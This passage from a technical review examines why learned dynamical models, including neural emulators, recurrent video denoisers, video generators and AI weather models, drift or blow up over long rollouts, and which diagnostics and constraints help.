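Training on one-step predictions reduces $d_n$ but does not directly control $J$. For a single variable with constant $J$ and $d$, the recursion gives $e_n = d\,(J^n - 1)/(J - 1)$. The error never exceeds $10d$ when $J = 0.9$, but reaches about $1{,}160d$ after 50 steps when $J = 1.1$.

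A growing error does not by itself mean that the model is faulty. In a chaotic system, the *correct* Jacobian also amplifies errors. The Lorenz system's largest exponent is 0.9, so an error of $10^{-6}$ grows to about 1 in some 15 time units even if the equations are perfect. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller buys fewer than eight more. Training could remove this growth only by giving the model the wrong Jacobian, and the model would then no longer be chaotic. (The same growth makes gradients explode when training runs through long sequences.)

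Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, separate the growth that belongs to the real system from the growth that the model adds. They record the model's one-step errors $d_n$ and insert them into a second recursion with the real system's Jacobian $J_P$:

$$e^P_{n+1} = J_P\,e^P_n + d_n, \qquad \rho_n = \frac{\|e_n\|}{\|e^P_n\|}.$$

The result $e^P_n$ is the error of a hypothetical model that has the same one-step errors but propagates them as the real system would. The amplification ratio $\rho_n$ is close to 1 if the model's Jacobian adds no extra error growth, and large if the model amplifies its errors much more than the real system would. Suppose the real system multiplies errors by 1.02 per step and the model multiplies them by 1.06. If each one-step error has size $d$, the total error after 50 steps is about $85d$ at the real system's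 growth rate and $290d$ at the model's, a ratio of 3.4.

They evaluate the ratio at one Lyapunov time, which is how long the real system takes to multiply a small error by $e \approx 2.7$. At much later times, errors stop growing because the attractor is bounded, and the linear recursion no longer applies.

### When correcting the Jacobian helps

Bangera and Gupta tested the ratio on small emulators, networks that replace one step of a numerical solver, for four chaotic equations in one space dimension. One emulator for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which has a Lyapunov time of 57 steps, had a one-step error of only 0.4% but lost its forecasting skill within four steps. That is far too soon for the system's own chaos to be the main cause.

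They fine-tuned 74 trained networks by matching each network's Jacobian to the solver's in the direction of the network's current rollout error. They counted a run as improved if its rollout error fell by more than 10%.

- Of the 34 runs with a ratio of at most 1.25, 1 improved.
- Of the 20 runs with a ratio of at least 4, all improved. Their error fell by an average factor of 8 for networks with about 9,000 weights and 55 for networks with about 33,000.
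- The remaining 20 runs gave mixed results.

Before fine-tuning, the rollout error is $\rho$ times the error of the imaginary model. Fine-tuning brings this ratio to about 1 but multiplies the one-step errors by some factor $c$, so the rollout error changes by a factor of about $c/\rho$. Among the smaller networks with ratios above 1.25, $c$ was typically 2.2, so a ratio of 2 would not have been enough for fine-tuning to reduce the rollout error. The smaller networks with ratios near 1 needed better one-step predictions, and fine-tuning raised their rollout error by an average factor of 1.7.

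Bangera and Gupta chose the thresholds of 1.25 and 4 after seeing the results, which makes them less reliable than the clean split suggests, though nearby values separate the runs about as well. The fine-tuning method beat matching along random directions in 28 of 35 runs, but adding noise to the training inputs did about as well as fine-tuning on the smaller networks, and it does not need the solver's Jacobian. Noise trains the network to return the correct next state from a slightly wrong present one, which discourages large Jacobians in general. Calculating $\rho$ still requires the real Jacobian, so a scientist who has only measurements cannot use the ratio for diagnosis.

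### Attractors and basins outside the data

Researchers who reconstruct dynamical systems judge models by their long-run behaviour, as Mikhaeil and colleagues did. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, define two errors for this purpose. The statistical error compares how much time the real system and the model spend in each part of the state space. The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model settles into the wrong kind of long-run behaviour. For that behaviour to count as right, the model's attractor must lie close to the real one, its Lyapunov exponents must have the right signs, and the largest must be nearly the right size. If a model misses an attractor completely, both errors grow in proportion to the size of that attractor's basin.

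Fitting data from one basin of attraction provably does not guarantee that a flexible model is correct in another. Trajectories never cross between basins, so one can change the equations inside an unobserved basin without altering any trajectory in the observed one. Infinitely many smooth models therefore fit the observed basin perfectly but are wrong elsewhere.

Their main test was the Duffing oscillator, which describes a particle with friction in a landscape with two valleys:

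$$\dot x = y, \qquad \dot y = -\tfrac12 y + x - \tfrac1{10}x^3.$$

A later study by Göring and colleagues used these coefficients, which put the stable equilibria at $x \approx \pm3.16$. They trained three common kinds of model on four trajectories from one basin, 50 times each. The models followed the training trajectories but generally failed to reproduce the other equilibrium, and more data from the same basin did not help. SINDy recovered both basins when its library contained the term $x^3$, and failed without it. With the right library, a single trajectory is enough unless it lies on a curve like the unit circle above, where several equations agree.

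Flexible networks can represent both basins, so the failure comes from training. Göring and colleagues took recurrent networks that already reproduced both basins and trained them further on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the basin used for training hardly changed. They also found that networks with the usual small starting weights begin with a single equilibrium, which favours models with only one attractor.

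The theorem allows a training method to choose a good model, and Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, found one that often does. They used reservoir computers, the echo state networks described earlier. A reservoir of 75 units, trained on ten Duffing trajectories that all ended in the left valley, also predicted the equilibrium in the right valley. It did so even when it received only the position $x$, with ten measurements to set its state.

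The training trajectories had to start from widely spread points. With $x$ and $y$ drawn from −10 to 10, the reservoir predicted the correct valley for most test trajectories. With a range of −4 to 4, it missed the second equilibrium and produced a false one near $x = 1.11$. This may be because a particle that starts with enough energy circles both valleys before friction traps it in one. The wide-ranging trajectories had therefore passed through the right-hand side on their way to the left, so the data included states close to the "unseen" basin.

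A pendulum swinging over three magnets is harder because its basins are finely intertwined. A reservoir of 2,500 units, trained on 100 trajectories that ended at the same magnet, predicted the correct magnet in 67% of tests, compared with 47% for guessing the nearest one. At one of the two unseen magnets, the model put the attractor in roughly the right place but got its stability wrong, producing a small permanent oscillation instead of a resting state. Norton and colleagues suspect that reservoirs extrapolate well because their training method favors small output weights and therefore simple solutions, but have no proof.

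### Predicting past a tipping point

A system can also behave in ways the data don't cover if the system itself changes. When a parameter such as temperature crosses a critical value, an equilibrium may become unstable and give way to oscillation or chaos. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) ask how a model trained only on one side of such a critical value can predict the system's behavior on the other side.

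Trede and colleagues start from models that learn a whole family of systems at once. The models for all the systems share most of their weights, and a small number of learned features, which often track the real parameter, adjust those weights for each system. Researchers can then predict a new regime by extrapolating the trend in the features. Earlier models of this kind usually failed to do this without retraining on data from the new regime, and Trede and colleagues trace the failures to three mismatches between the models and real systems.

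In the model, a feature can affect every entry of the Jacobian, although a parameter in the real equations often affects only a few. The extra effects are harmless within the training range but grow as the feature moves beyond it. A penalty that makes most entries independent of the feature reduces the problem. Neural ODEs trained with this penalty on data from the Lorenz system when it had two stable equilibria also reproduced its chaotic regime. Those trained without it failed at the transition to chaos.

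The second mismatch arises because changing a parameter may move an equilibrium at one rate and change the stability around it at another, while a single feature links the two rates. Trede and colleagues therefore use one feature for the weights that enter the Jacobian and another for the constant terms that only shift the vector field. They tested this on the Selkov equations, a two-variable model of oscillating chemical reactions. Models split this way, trained only at parameter values where the system settles, predicted both the onset of oscillation and the later return to rest. Giving an ordinary model a second feature did not have this effect.

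The third mismatch remains. For $\dot x = px$, the exact update over one step is

$$x_{k+1} = e^{p\Delta t}x_k = \big(1 + p\Delta t + \tfrac12p^2\Delta t^2 + \dots\big)x_k,$$

and a discrete-time model whose weights depend linearly on the feature cannot follow the squared term. If such a model learns the linear part correctly and $\Delta t = 0.1$, its multiplier is off by 0.005 at $p = 1$ and by 0.72 at $p = 10$. Trede and colleagues use the size of the missing term to estimate how far one can extrapolate. Neural ODEs avoid this error because they learn $\dot x$ itself. All the methods assume that the parameter enters the real equations in a simple form, and the demonstrations so far use small simulated systems.

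### Models that are forced to be stable

If an unstable rollout is the main worry, one can rule it out in the design. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, train an ordinary network $\hat f$ together with a second network $V$ that serves as its Lyapunov function. The model is

$$\dot x = \hat f(x) - \nabla V(x)\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla V(x)\cdot\hat f(x) + \alpha V(x)\big)}{\|\nabla V(x)\|^2}.$$

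Where $\hat f$ already makes $V$ fall at the rate $\alpha V$ or faster, the ReLU is zero and $\hat f$ is unchanged. Elsewhere, the correction subtracts just enough motion in the direction of increasing $V$ to give $\dot V = -\alpha V$. The architecture of $V$ makes it convex with its minimum at zero, so it has no other local minimum where the state could get stuck. An optional invertible change of coordinates allows $V$ to be non-convex. Zero is then globally exponentially stable for *any* weights, even before training.

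This design avoids the usual search for a Lyapunov function, because forcing a system to satisfy a given one takes only one line of algebra. It suits systems that come to rest. On a damped pendulum with eight links, the model's error fell towards the end of a long run, as both the real and the predicted pendulum settled, while an unconstrained network's error kept rising.

For other systems, the guarantee is false. Suppose $\hat f$ has perfectly learned the one-bit memory $\dot x = -x + 2\tanh x$. With $V = x^2/2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correction leaves the equation unchanged where $|x|$ is above about 2.03 and replaces it with $\dot x = -0.05x$ elsewhere. A real trajectory from $x = 3$ settles at 1.915. The model's trajectory follows it almost all the way and then decays towards zero, halving about every 14 time units. A short test would show little error, although the model lacks the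 two stable states that store the bit. No other choice of $V$ would preserve both, because the theorem allows only one equilibrium. If the real system is unstable, such as $\dot x = 0.1x$, the model predicts decay where the real state grows. Abuduweili and Liu's theorem showed how this harms a controller designed on such a model.

*Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to discrete time. If the value of $V$ at the proposed next state $\hat f(x)$ exceeds $\beta V(x)$, with $\beta < 1$, the model shrinks that state towards zero until the value no longer exceeds this bound. The paper also covers random systems, but its stability condition requires the noise to vanish as the predicted state approaches zero. A model of this type would eventually stop fluctuating, so it could not reproduce the small, continuing temperature changes in a room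 controlled by a thermostat.

Robots often need more than one resting position, for instance when an object may go in either of two places. *Learning Deep Dynamical Systems using Stable Neural ODEs* (Sochopoulos, Gienger and Vijayakumar, 2024) therefore allows $V$ to be zero at several points. The designer has to list the attractors in advance, so the method doesn't determine how many the real system has. The state may also converge to points the designer did not choose, if the slope of $V$ is zero there. As with Hopfield's energy, $V$ must keep falling whenever the state is not at a resting point, so the model cannot represent a lasting oscillation.

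## Recurrent video networks that fail on long sequences

A recurrent video denoiser receives one noisy frame at a time. Its state is a set of images computed by its convolutional layers, which lets it combine information from many frames. Backpropagation through video needs so much memory that engineers usually train these networks on clips of about ten frames or fewer, although users may then run them for hours.

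Tanay and colleagues retrained a published denoiser and ran it on four one-minute videos. On each video, the output stayed clean for between 200 and 1,500 frames. Then coloured blotches appeared at random places and spread until they covered the picture, and the network never recovered.

### Failures that take seconds or minutes to appear

To see how common this was, they built six denoisers from two convolutional designs and three kinds of feedback. They trained all six on seven-frame clips and ran each on two and a half hours of video, about 200,000 frames. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error in decibels (dB), where higher is better. A PSNR below zero means a larger error than showing black for white in every pixel. Whenever a network's PSNR fell below zero, they recorded how many frames it had lasted and reset its state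 to zero.

Three of the six networks broke down, including both that fed back internal features but neither of the two that fed back only the finished frame. In the worst network, 80% of the failures began between frames 29 and 75, or one to three seconds into the video. In another network, a tenth of the failures began after frame 5,709, almost four minutes in. This network also processed two of the four one-minute videos without failing, so someone who tested it on only those two would have called it stable.

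The usual benchmark could not reveal the problem because its clips also had seven frames. The worst network had the second-best PSNR of the six on the seventh frame. Suppose a feedback loop amplifies an error by 5% per frame. The error grows by about a third over the six passes in a seven-frame clip, and the benefit of combining frames can easily outweigh that. After 200 passes, the error has grown 17,000-fold. The amplification also depends on what the video shows, so it is hard to predict when a network will fail.

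### Why the layer norms gave no warning

The loop contracts if the product of its layers' spectral norms is below 1. In these denoisers the norms were typically around 6, which would give a product of about 60 million for a plain chain of ten layers. The stable networks had much the same norms as the unstable ones. The product is such a loose bound that a loop with a huge value can either contract or diverge.

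### Searching for a video that breaks the network

Tanay and colleagues therefore looked for harmful videos directly, with a method borrowed from adversarial attacks on classifiers:

1. Start with 81 small frames of random pixels, and set the network's state to zero.
2. Run the network and read the central pixel of the middle output frame.
3. Use gradients to change the input pixels, within their allowed range, so that this value becomes more extreme.
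4. Repeat about 1,000 times, then inspect the whole sequence.

In a stable network, only recent frames affect the chosen pixel, about 17 of them in one example, and the later output stays normal. In an unstable network, the search also alters frames from the distant past, and the output is still diverging 40 frames after the middle frame. For all six denoisers, the search gave the same result as the test on 200,000 frames. It detected instability even in the network that sometimes ran for thousands of frames before failing.

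Finding an input on which the network fails is conclusive for practical purposes, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence. Where the loop contracts, the gradient with respect to old frames vanishes, so it can't guide the search towards distant states where the loop might expand. The search can also miss failures that need larger images or more time to build up. When it finds no failure, Tanay and colleagues claim only "reasonable confidence".

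### Two constraints and what they cost

The *hard constraint* keeps the norm of every convolution in the loop below 1. The product of the norms is then also below 1, so the loop contracts under every input. To enforce the constraint, Tanay and colleagues developed stable rank normalisation of the layer (SRNL), which estimates the norm of the full convolution by the power method and rescales the filter during training. An earlier algorithm estimated the norm from the reshaped filter, a shortcut that left norms of about 2.5 where the target was 1.

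The *soft constraint* allows a norm of 2 but lowers the stable rank,

$$\mathrm{srank}(W) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the singular values of the layer. Four singular values of 2 give a stable rank of 4, while one of 2 and three of 0.5 give about 1.19. A layer with a low stable rank stretches few directions strongly, so the next layer is less likely to stretch the same ones again. But it still can. The unit $x_{k+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_k)$ has a stable rank of 1, the lowest possible, and doubles every positive state at each step.

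A third option is to multiply the fed-back features by a factor below 1, without changing the trained network. The table compares all three options on the worst of the six denoisers.

| Version | PSNR on seventh frame | Extra squared error | Stable on 200,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 35.74 dB | – | No |
| Hard constraint (norm 1) | 35.31 dB | 10% | Yes |
| Soft constraint (norm 2, low stable rank) | 35.59 dB | 4% | Yes |
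| Feedback damped by 0.55 | 34.62 dB | 29% | Yes |

The unconstrained network scored 34.35 dB on the first frame, where it has no history to use. Damping therefore removed about four-fifths of the gain from recurrence. The soft constraint looks best, but Tanay and colleagues found a safe stable rank by trial, since higher settings were still unstable.

The hard constraint in the table allows norms of 1, which stop differences between states from growing but don't keep the state itself bounded. For example, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$ has norm 1 and grows without limit under a constant nonzero input. Proving that the state stays bounded requires norms strictly below 1, which Tanay and colleagues recommend for safety-critical uses. A skip connection inside the loop would need a separate check, because the standard bound for a residual layer is never below 1.

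Tanay and colleagues also tested whether training on longer clips would prevent the failure. To fit the clips into memory, they shrank one network to a single internal convolution, then trained versions on 7, 14, 28 and 56 frames. The 56-frame version still failed on long videos, and its quality dropped sharply several times during training, probably because gradients exploded. The experiment used a tiny network and artificial motion, so it doesn't show that long clips would be useless for a full-sized network.

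### Still scenes are the hardest

*Stable Long-Term Recurrent Video Super-Resolution* (Chiche, Woiselle and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in networks that turn low-resolution video into sharp video. It tests the networks on four videos of 172 to 379 frames in which the camera barely moves.

| Network | PSNR, first 50 frames | PSNR, last 50 frames |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrence, three input frames | 32.20 dB | 32.07 dB |
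| FRVSR (recurrent) | 32.15 dB | 27.68 dB |
| RSDN (recurrent) | 33.46 dB | 27.98 dB |
| RLSP (recurrent) | 33.08 dB | 30.57 dB |
| RLSP, soft constraint | 32.45 dB | 29.98 dB |
| RLSP, hard constraint | 30.98 dB | 30.95 dB |
| MRVSR (only the loop constrained) | 32.80 dB | 32.62 dB |

Chiche and colleagues trace the failures to the short training clips, which reward a network for adding fine detail quickly. In a still scene, the network keeps adding detail to the same pixels long after the tenth frame. Motion makes old information useless, so the network learns to discard it, along with the excess detail. In one video, artifacts covered a motionless branch but not the bird moving on it.

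The soft constraint failed here with the same settings that had stabilised the denoiser, which confirms that it does not guarantee stability. The hard constraint worked but blurred the picture. Unlike denoising, super-resolution has to amplify fine detail, and a network cannot do that if every layer is in a non-expanding loop.

The remedy, MRVSR, puts unconstrained layers before and after a small constrained loop. The outer layers can amplify differences without the effect compounding, because their output never returns to them. On ordinary short clips, MRVSR scored 0.56 dB below RLSP.

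Mori and Ukita (2024), in *Time-series Initialization and Conditioning for Video-agnostic Stabilization of Video Super-Resolution*, used artificial videos to test how motion affects artifacts. When a video repeated a single frame, artifacts increased with the video's length and texture. Making the video by sliding a window across the frame reduced them, and faster sliding reduced them further.

Mori and Ukita's remedy is to run the network through a whole training video, store its states, and then train on 15-frame clips that start from those stored states instead of fresh ones. On the still videos of Chiche and colleagues, this raised the PSNR of a network called BasicVSR from 23.23 to 31.99 dB, close to MRVSR's 32.26 dB in the same comparison. On a mixed set of long videos, the method beat MRVSR by 2.3 dB. So a network may not need long training clips if its training starts from the states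 that long videos produce. But after training on fast-moving scenes, the same method reached only 24.23 dB on the still videos, and Mori and Ukita conclude that recurrent networks cannot completely avoid accumulating errors.

### Restoration models in 2025 and 2026

A restoration network receives a new measurement with every frame, so it can correct its state the way an observer does. Recent systems rely heavily on this. *LoCoVSR* (2026) conditions each frame on the original low-resolution video, because feeding reconstructed frames back into the model made errors build up. *Accelerating Video Inverse Problem Solvers with Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2026) processes a video in chunks and forces the output to agree with the measured input again at every seventh chunk, which prevented visible drift on a 960-frame video. *LPM* (2026) first restores widely spaced keyframes and uses them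 as fixed references for the frames in between.

Tests for drift have also become more common. *InfVSR* (2025) reports quality for successive segments of long videos and finds no steady decline. *Streaming-Aware Diffusion for Real-Time Video Super-Resolution via Cross-Step Attention* (2026) compares the first, middle and final thirds of its test videos and finds no accumulated error. Those videos come from REDS4 and have only 100 frames each and plenty of motion, so the test doesn't cover the conditions under which the older networks failed.

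Researchers are still developing provable constraints as an alternative, at least for single images. In *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, Shukla and Nair (2026) built denoisers with a Lipschitz constant below 1 that come closer to the quality of unconstrained denoisers than earlier provable designs did.

### Video generators that drift

A video generator receives no measurements that could correct its errors. Many current generators produce a few frames at a time, starting each block from random noise and removing the noise in several steps while conditioning on the blocks already finished. A long video is therefore a rollout, in which each new block depends on the model's own earlier output. *FreqForcing* (2026) describes this as a positive feedback loop in which errors enter the stored history and make the next block worse.

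*Hindsight Forcing* (2026) compares one-minute videos from models trained on five-second videos. CausVid's output turned bright yellow from 15 seconds onward, Causal Forcing's collapsed at 25 seconds, and Self Forcing's developed a dark tint and noise after 35 seconds. In *Trajectory Forcing*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much image quality changed between the first and last five seconds of 30-second videos. It changed by about 0.6 points out of 100 for two generators trained specifically for long videos, and by between 1.4 and 4.4 points for five others.

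A small change does not always mean a good video. As *LongTake* (2026) points out, a generator whose output is poor throughout also gets a low drift score. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HiAR*, ran into another shortcut. Their method adds noise to the history, so that if the previous block is the correct picture $x$ plus an error $\delta$, the next block receives

$$(1-\sigma)(x + \delta) + \sigma\eta,$$

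where $\eta$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1. This weakens the error, but it weakens the picture equally, so $\sigma$ must leave enough of the picture to continue the scene. With further training, the model increasingly produced near-static videos, which are easier to keep free of errors. Zou and colleagues had to add a second training objective to preserve motion. The final model's drift score at 20 seconds was 0.257, compared with 0.355 for Self Forcing and 0.842 for CausVid.

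Self Forcing drifts even though it trains on its own output, so exposure bias cannot fully explain the drift. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Gradient Forcing for Robust Few-Step Autoregressive Video Generation*, attribute it to the model's sensitivity to errors in the history. When they slightly altered one finished block and kept all later random noise the same, the artifacts appeared earlier and grew worse.

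Making the generator contract would remove this sensitivity, but it would also make the generator forget the scene, since the text prompt alone doesn't determine what the video has shown so far. Xia and colleagues therefore target only the responses to the history that damage the quality of later blocks. They use gradients to find the small change to one block that does the most damage, then train the generator to continue well from both the original and the altered history. Tanay and colleagues used this kind of search for diagnosis.

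With five-second training runs, its quality stayed almost constant over four minutes, rising 0.03 points, while five other generators lost between 0.96 and 2.61 points. The change had to be chosen by gradient. Using random noise of the same size instead lowered the four-minute score from 84.8 to 75.1, below the 82.5 of plain Self Forcing, although noise had worked well for Bangera and Gupta's small emulators. The only evidence is a test on 120 prompts, with no bound for other prompts or longer videos.

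Interactive "world models", which let a user steer the camera through a generated scene, can fail in ways that a quality score doesn't measure. *WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ran ten of them more than 1,600 times, for up to three minutes each. Older models often collapsed abruptly and newer ones usually declined more slowly, but the trend is uneven. Scores for scene content fell by between 0.015 and 0.093 points per second on a ten-point scale, and recent models had both the slowest and the fastest declines. Individual frames often still looked plausible after objects had lost their shape. When the camera left a place and returned from another direction, the models frequently generated an entirely different scene.

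Some long-run failures came from the software rather than the learned dynamics. Code written for short runs often became unstable after 30 to 60 seconds because its memory use grew and it passed the state incorrectly from one block to the next. Wang, Peng and colleagues had to fix that code before they could measure the models themselves.

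## Weather and fluid models that drift or blow up

A machine-learned weather model usually trains on single steps. It receives maps of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at several heights, and predicts the same maps six hours later. For a longer forecast, its output becomes its next input:

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k).$$

This is the general form of a recurrent network, whatever the design of $f$. The state $x_k$ is the set of maps, and $u_k$ is the external input, such as the date or prescribed sea temperatures. Unlike a video denoiser, the model receives no new measurements that could correct its state.

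The atmosphere is chaotic, so contraction would be the wrong goal for a weather model. A good long run stays bounded, follows the seasons and has a realistic climate.

### Eight weather models run for two years

Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, started eight published models from the weather of 1 January 2024 (a year earlier for one of them, FuXi) and ran each for 2,920 steps. They compared the results with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which all eight models had trained. They defined three kinds of failure:

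- *Blow-up*: the highest or lowest value on the globe grows exponentially over a 30-day window and leaves the historical range by a wide margin. The reported day is the start of that window.
- *Loss of seasons*: for at least 15 days, the maps differ from the average for that time of year by much more than the real weather does. To set the limit, Lehmann and colleagues treated the real record, shifted by 30 days, as if it were a forecast.
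- *Excess small-scale energy*: patterns less than 400 km across are stronger for more than 30 days than their maximum between 1990 and 2019.

The table shows the day on which each failure began for air temperature two metres above the ground.

| Model | Type of network | Blow-up | Loss of seasons | Excess small-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Transformer | None | None | None |
| SFNO | Fourier | None | None | None |
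| DLESyM | Convolutional | None | None | None |
| Pangu-Weather | Transformer | None | 126 | None |
| GraphCast | Graph | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | Graph | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | Fourier | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | Transformer | 5 | 109 | 12 |

DLESyM is the only convolutional network of the eight. It also contains gated recurrent units, simpler relatives of the LSTM, so it has an internal memory in addition to the output it feeds back as input. Graph networks pass information between neighbouring points of a mesh, and Fourier networks filter the maps by wavelength. At least one model of every type except the convolutional one blew up, but a single convolutional model is too few to attribute the difference to convolution.

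Staying bounded does not make a weather model realistic. Pangu-Weather never blew up, but it settled into a global state that no longer changed with the seasons. Lehmann and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model receives no information about the date. It would have to infer the season from the weather itself.

A model can also fail in one place or one variable long before the rest. In AIFS, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface blew up near the poles from day 21, while the near-surface wind stayed stable for the full two years. The measure of seasons averages over the globe, so it missed such local failures. The energy measure also missed some, registering an excess in GraphCast only on day 636, although the wind maps had visible artifacts by day 250.

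The starting date affects whether and when a model blows up. Across ten starting dates, GraphCast's near-surface temperature blew up after an average of 305 days, with a standard deviation of 113 days. SFNO did not blow up in the January 2024 run, but its temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up, blew up from some of the other dates.

Even a model that passes all three tests can produce the wrong climate. Of the 1,461 days from 2021 through 2024, 124 were unusually cold for the time of year in the Amazon region. SFNO's run had 1,177 such days, and DLESyM's had none.

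### Starting from noise

To test how the models handle damaged inputs, Lehmann and colleagues added random noise as large as each variable's normal variation and compared the result with a run without noise. In Aurora and SFNO, the difference between the runs first shrank as the models removed the noise. It then grew and levelled off, because the two runs had developed different but realistic weather. These models therefore behave as if they had a chaotic attractor with a wide basin. Aurora also produced realistic weather within about 50 steps when it started from a picture of a cat.

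In GraphCast, the difference soon grew exponentially. Pangu-Weather removed the noise but ended up with unrealistic maps. SFNO's basin of attraction seems narrower than Aurora's, since noise ten times as strong made SFNO diverge while Aurora still recovered.

The date strongly influences models that take it as an input. When Aurora and AIFS were given January weather labelled as June, both moved to June-like conditions within days. When the date was held fixed, they lost the seasonal cycle. A long run can therefore follow the seasons because of the date input, long after it has lost any useful information about the weather it started from.

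### Small changes in accuracy, large changes in climate

One-step accuracy is a poor guide to how a model behaves over long runs. Lehmann and colleagues trained smaller versions of Aurora and SFNO and changed one design choice at a time. Removing the skip connections, which carry information past some of the layers, raised the validation loss by about 11% in Aurora and 5% in SFNO. But near-surface temperature lost its seasonal cycle after 8 days in Aurora and 78 days in SFNO, while the unmodified versions kept it for four years.

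Results also depended on whether a network was trained to predict the next state or only the change from the present one. Training the small Aurora to predict the change made it blow up after 72 days, but the same choice improved SFNO. GraphCast and AIFS predict changes, which may help explain their instability, but nobody has tested this by retraining them to predict the next state.

Many other choices had little effect on stability, including normalisation type and attention window size. A finer internal grid did not destabilise SFNO, although earlier work had attributed its stability to removing fine detail. Width affected the simulated climate. Aurora lost the seasonal cycle in near-surface temperature after 67 days when its width was halved, while a shallower network of full width kept it.

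### What makes a rollout fail

Besides target and architecture, researchers have proposed four causes of unstable rollouts:

- *Spectral bias*: the network learns large patterns well and small ones badly.
- *Error growth*: the learned Jacobian amplifies one-step errors more than the real system would.
- *Unresolved variables*: the network cannot see everything that determines the next state.
- *Unfamiliar inputs*: the model's own output soon differs from anything in its training data.

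Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, argued that spectral bias explains the instability. After a single step, a forecast of upper-level wind correlated almost perfectly with ERA5, but its small-scale spectrum was already wrong, and that error had grown by day 10. The usual training loss barely penalizes such errors, because a pattern with 1% of the amplitude of another contributes only 0.01% as much to the squared error.

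*Lazy Diffusion* (Sambamurthy and Chattopadhyay, 2025) describes how spectral bias can push a model's state away from the training data, as small-scale errors enter the next input and contaminate the larger patterns.

An experiment on Pangu-Weather supports part of this chain. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run the tests under human supervision. When the 24-hour version of the model ran on its own output, the global near-surface temperature fell by 0.034 K per day. The model cooled less over the next day when it was restarted from the real weather for that date than when it continued from its own output. By day 10 the forecast had also lost fine detail. Smoothing the real weather maps before giving them to the model reproduced most of the extra cooling.

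This experiment changed only the detail in the input, so it is better evidence of cause than a correlation between blurred maps and drift. However, it explains a slow bias in Pangu-Weather, which does not blow up. In GraphCast and AIFS, the problem starts with *too much* small-scale energy, which then spreads to larger scales. Excess energy is not enough to cause a blow-up, since small Aurora models trained at fine resolution accumulated it over four years and remained stable.

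The evidence for unresolved variables as a general cause is weaker. Cutting the small Aurora from 13 atmospheric levels to 3 removed much of its information about the atmosphere, but the model remained stable and kept its seasons. Unresolved variables could still matter in other models, or for the accuracy of the simulated climate.

If unfamiliar inputs are the problem, training on slightly wrong inputs should help. Sambamurthy and Chattopadhyay added noise to the training inputs, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 times the typical one-step error. They combined this with a diffusion model, which generates each new state by removing noise, and changed its training so that fine detail stays visible for longer. Their networks are mainly convolutional. The combination stabilised long runs of simulated turbulence and a 1,000-day run of surface currents in the Gulf of Mexico.

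### Predicting instability from eigenvalues

*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of the learned Jacobian meant to find a bad model before anyone runs it for long. The test computes the Jacobian at the starting state and takes the size $a$ of its largest eigenvalue. If each step adds an error of size $\varepsilon$, the earlier error recursion gives an error of $\varepsilon\,(a^k - 1)/(a - 1)$ after $k$ steps.

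They trained 29 networks on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, most of them with time steps of $\Delta t = 0.001$. None was convolutional in the ordinary sense. Two predicted the next state directly. The other 27 predicted a rate of change, which a numerical integrator turned into a step. For the explicit integrators, this means

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\,H(x_k), \qquad J = I + \Delta t\,\nabla H.$$

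The identity matrix $I$ keeps the eigenvalues close to 1 as long as $\Delta t\,\nabla H$ is small.

The two direct networks had largest eigenvalues of 1.049 and 1.062, compared with about 1.0002 for a typical integrated one. At 1,000 steps per unit of time, these correspond to growth rates of 48 and 60 for the direct networks and 0.2 for the integrated one. The largest Lyapunov exponent of the real system is roughly 0.1. As expected from these rates, the direct networks lost all accuracy within tens to hundreds of steps, while errors in the integrated ones grew slowly.

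The test is much less informative among the 27 integrated networks. Two of them had the same largest eigenvalue, 1.00021, but their errors after ten steps differed by a factor of about 135 because their one-step errors $\varepsilon$ differed. Ainslie and colleagues found that their formula predicted the ten-step error well, but this hardly tests the eigenvalue, because the formula gives $10.009\,\varepsilon$ with $a = 1.0002$ and $10\,\varepsilon$ with no amplification.

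An eigenvalue close to 1 doesn't show that a network has learned the right dynamics either, because the small time step produces one almost automatically. Learning the equation more accurately would have made these models blow up, because the real system damps its finest waves so strongly that an explicit Euler step of 0.001 would multiply them by about −1,070. The networks avoid this because their learned rate of change is too smooth at small scales, which also causes their spectral bias.

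An eigenvalue near 1 also doesn't guarantee a stable long run. Several of the integrated networks drifted during runs of 100,000 steps because their one-step errors were too large. But a network with an eigenvalue of 1.019 and a time step of 0.1 stayed stable. Its growth rate was only 0.19 per unit of time, and the nonlinear dynamics stopped small errors from growing forever. Bangera and Gupta point out that a chaotic system should have an eigenvalue above 1, so their amplification ratio compares the model with the real system's Jacobian.

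Eigenvalues can also miss growth that builds up from one Jacobian to the next, as in the earlier two-neuron example. Very small time steps limit this effect because they keep every Jacobian close to the identity. The Jacobians of direct models, and of models that take large steps, need not be close to the identity. This may be why predicting a change worked well here but made the small Aurora blow up. Six hours is a long step for weather, so the change in one step need not be small.

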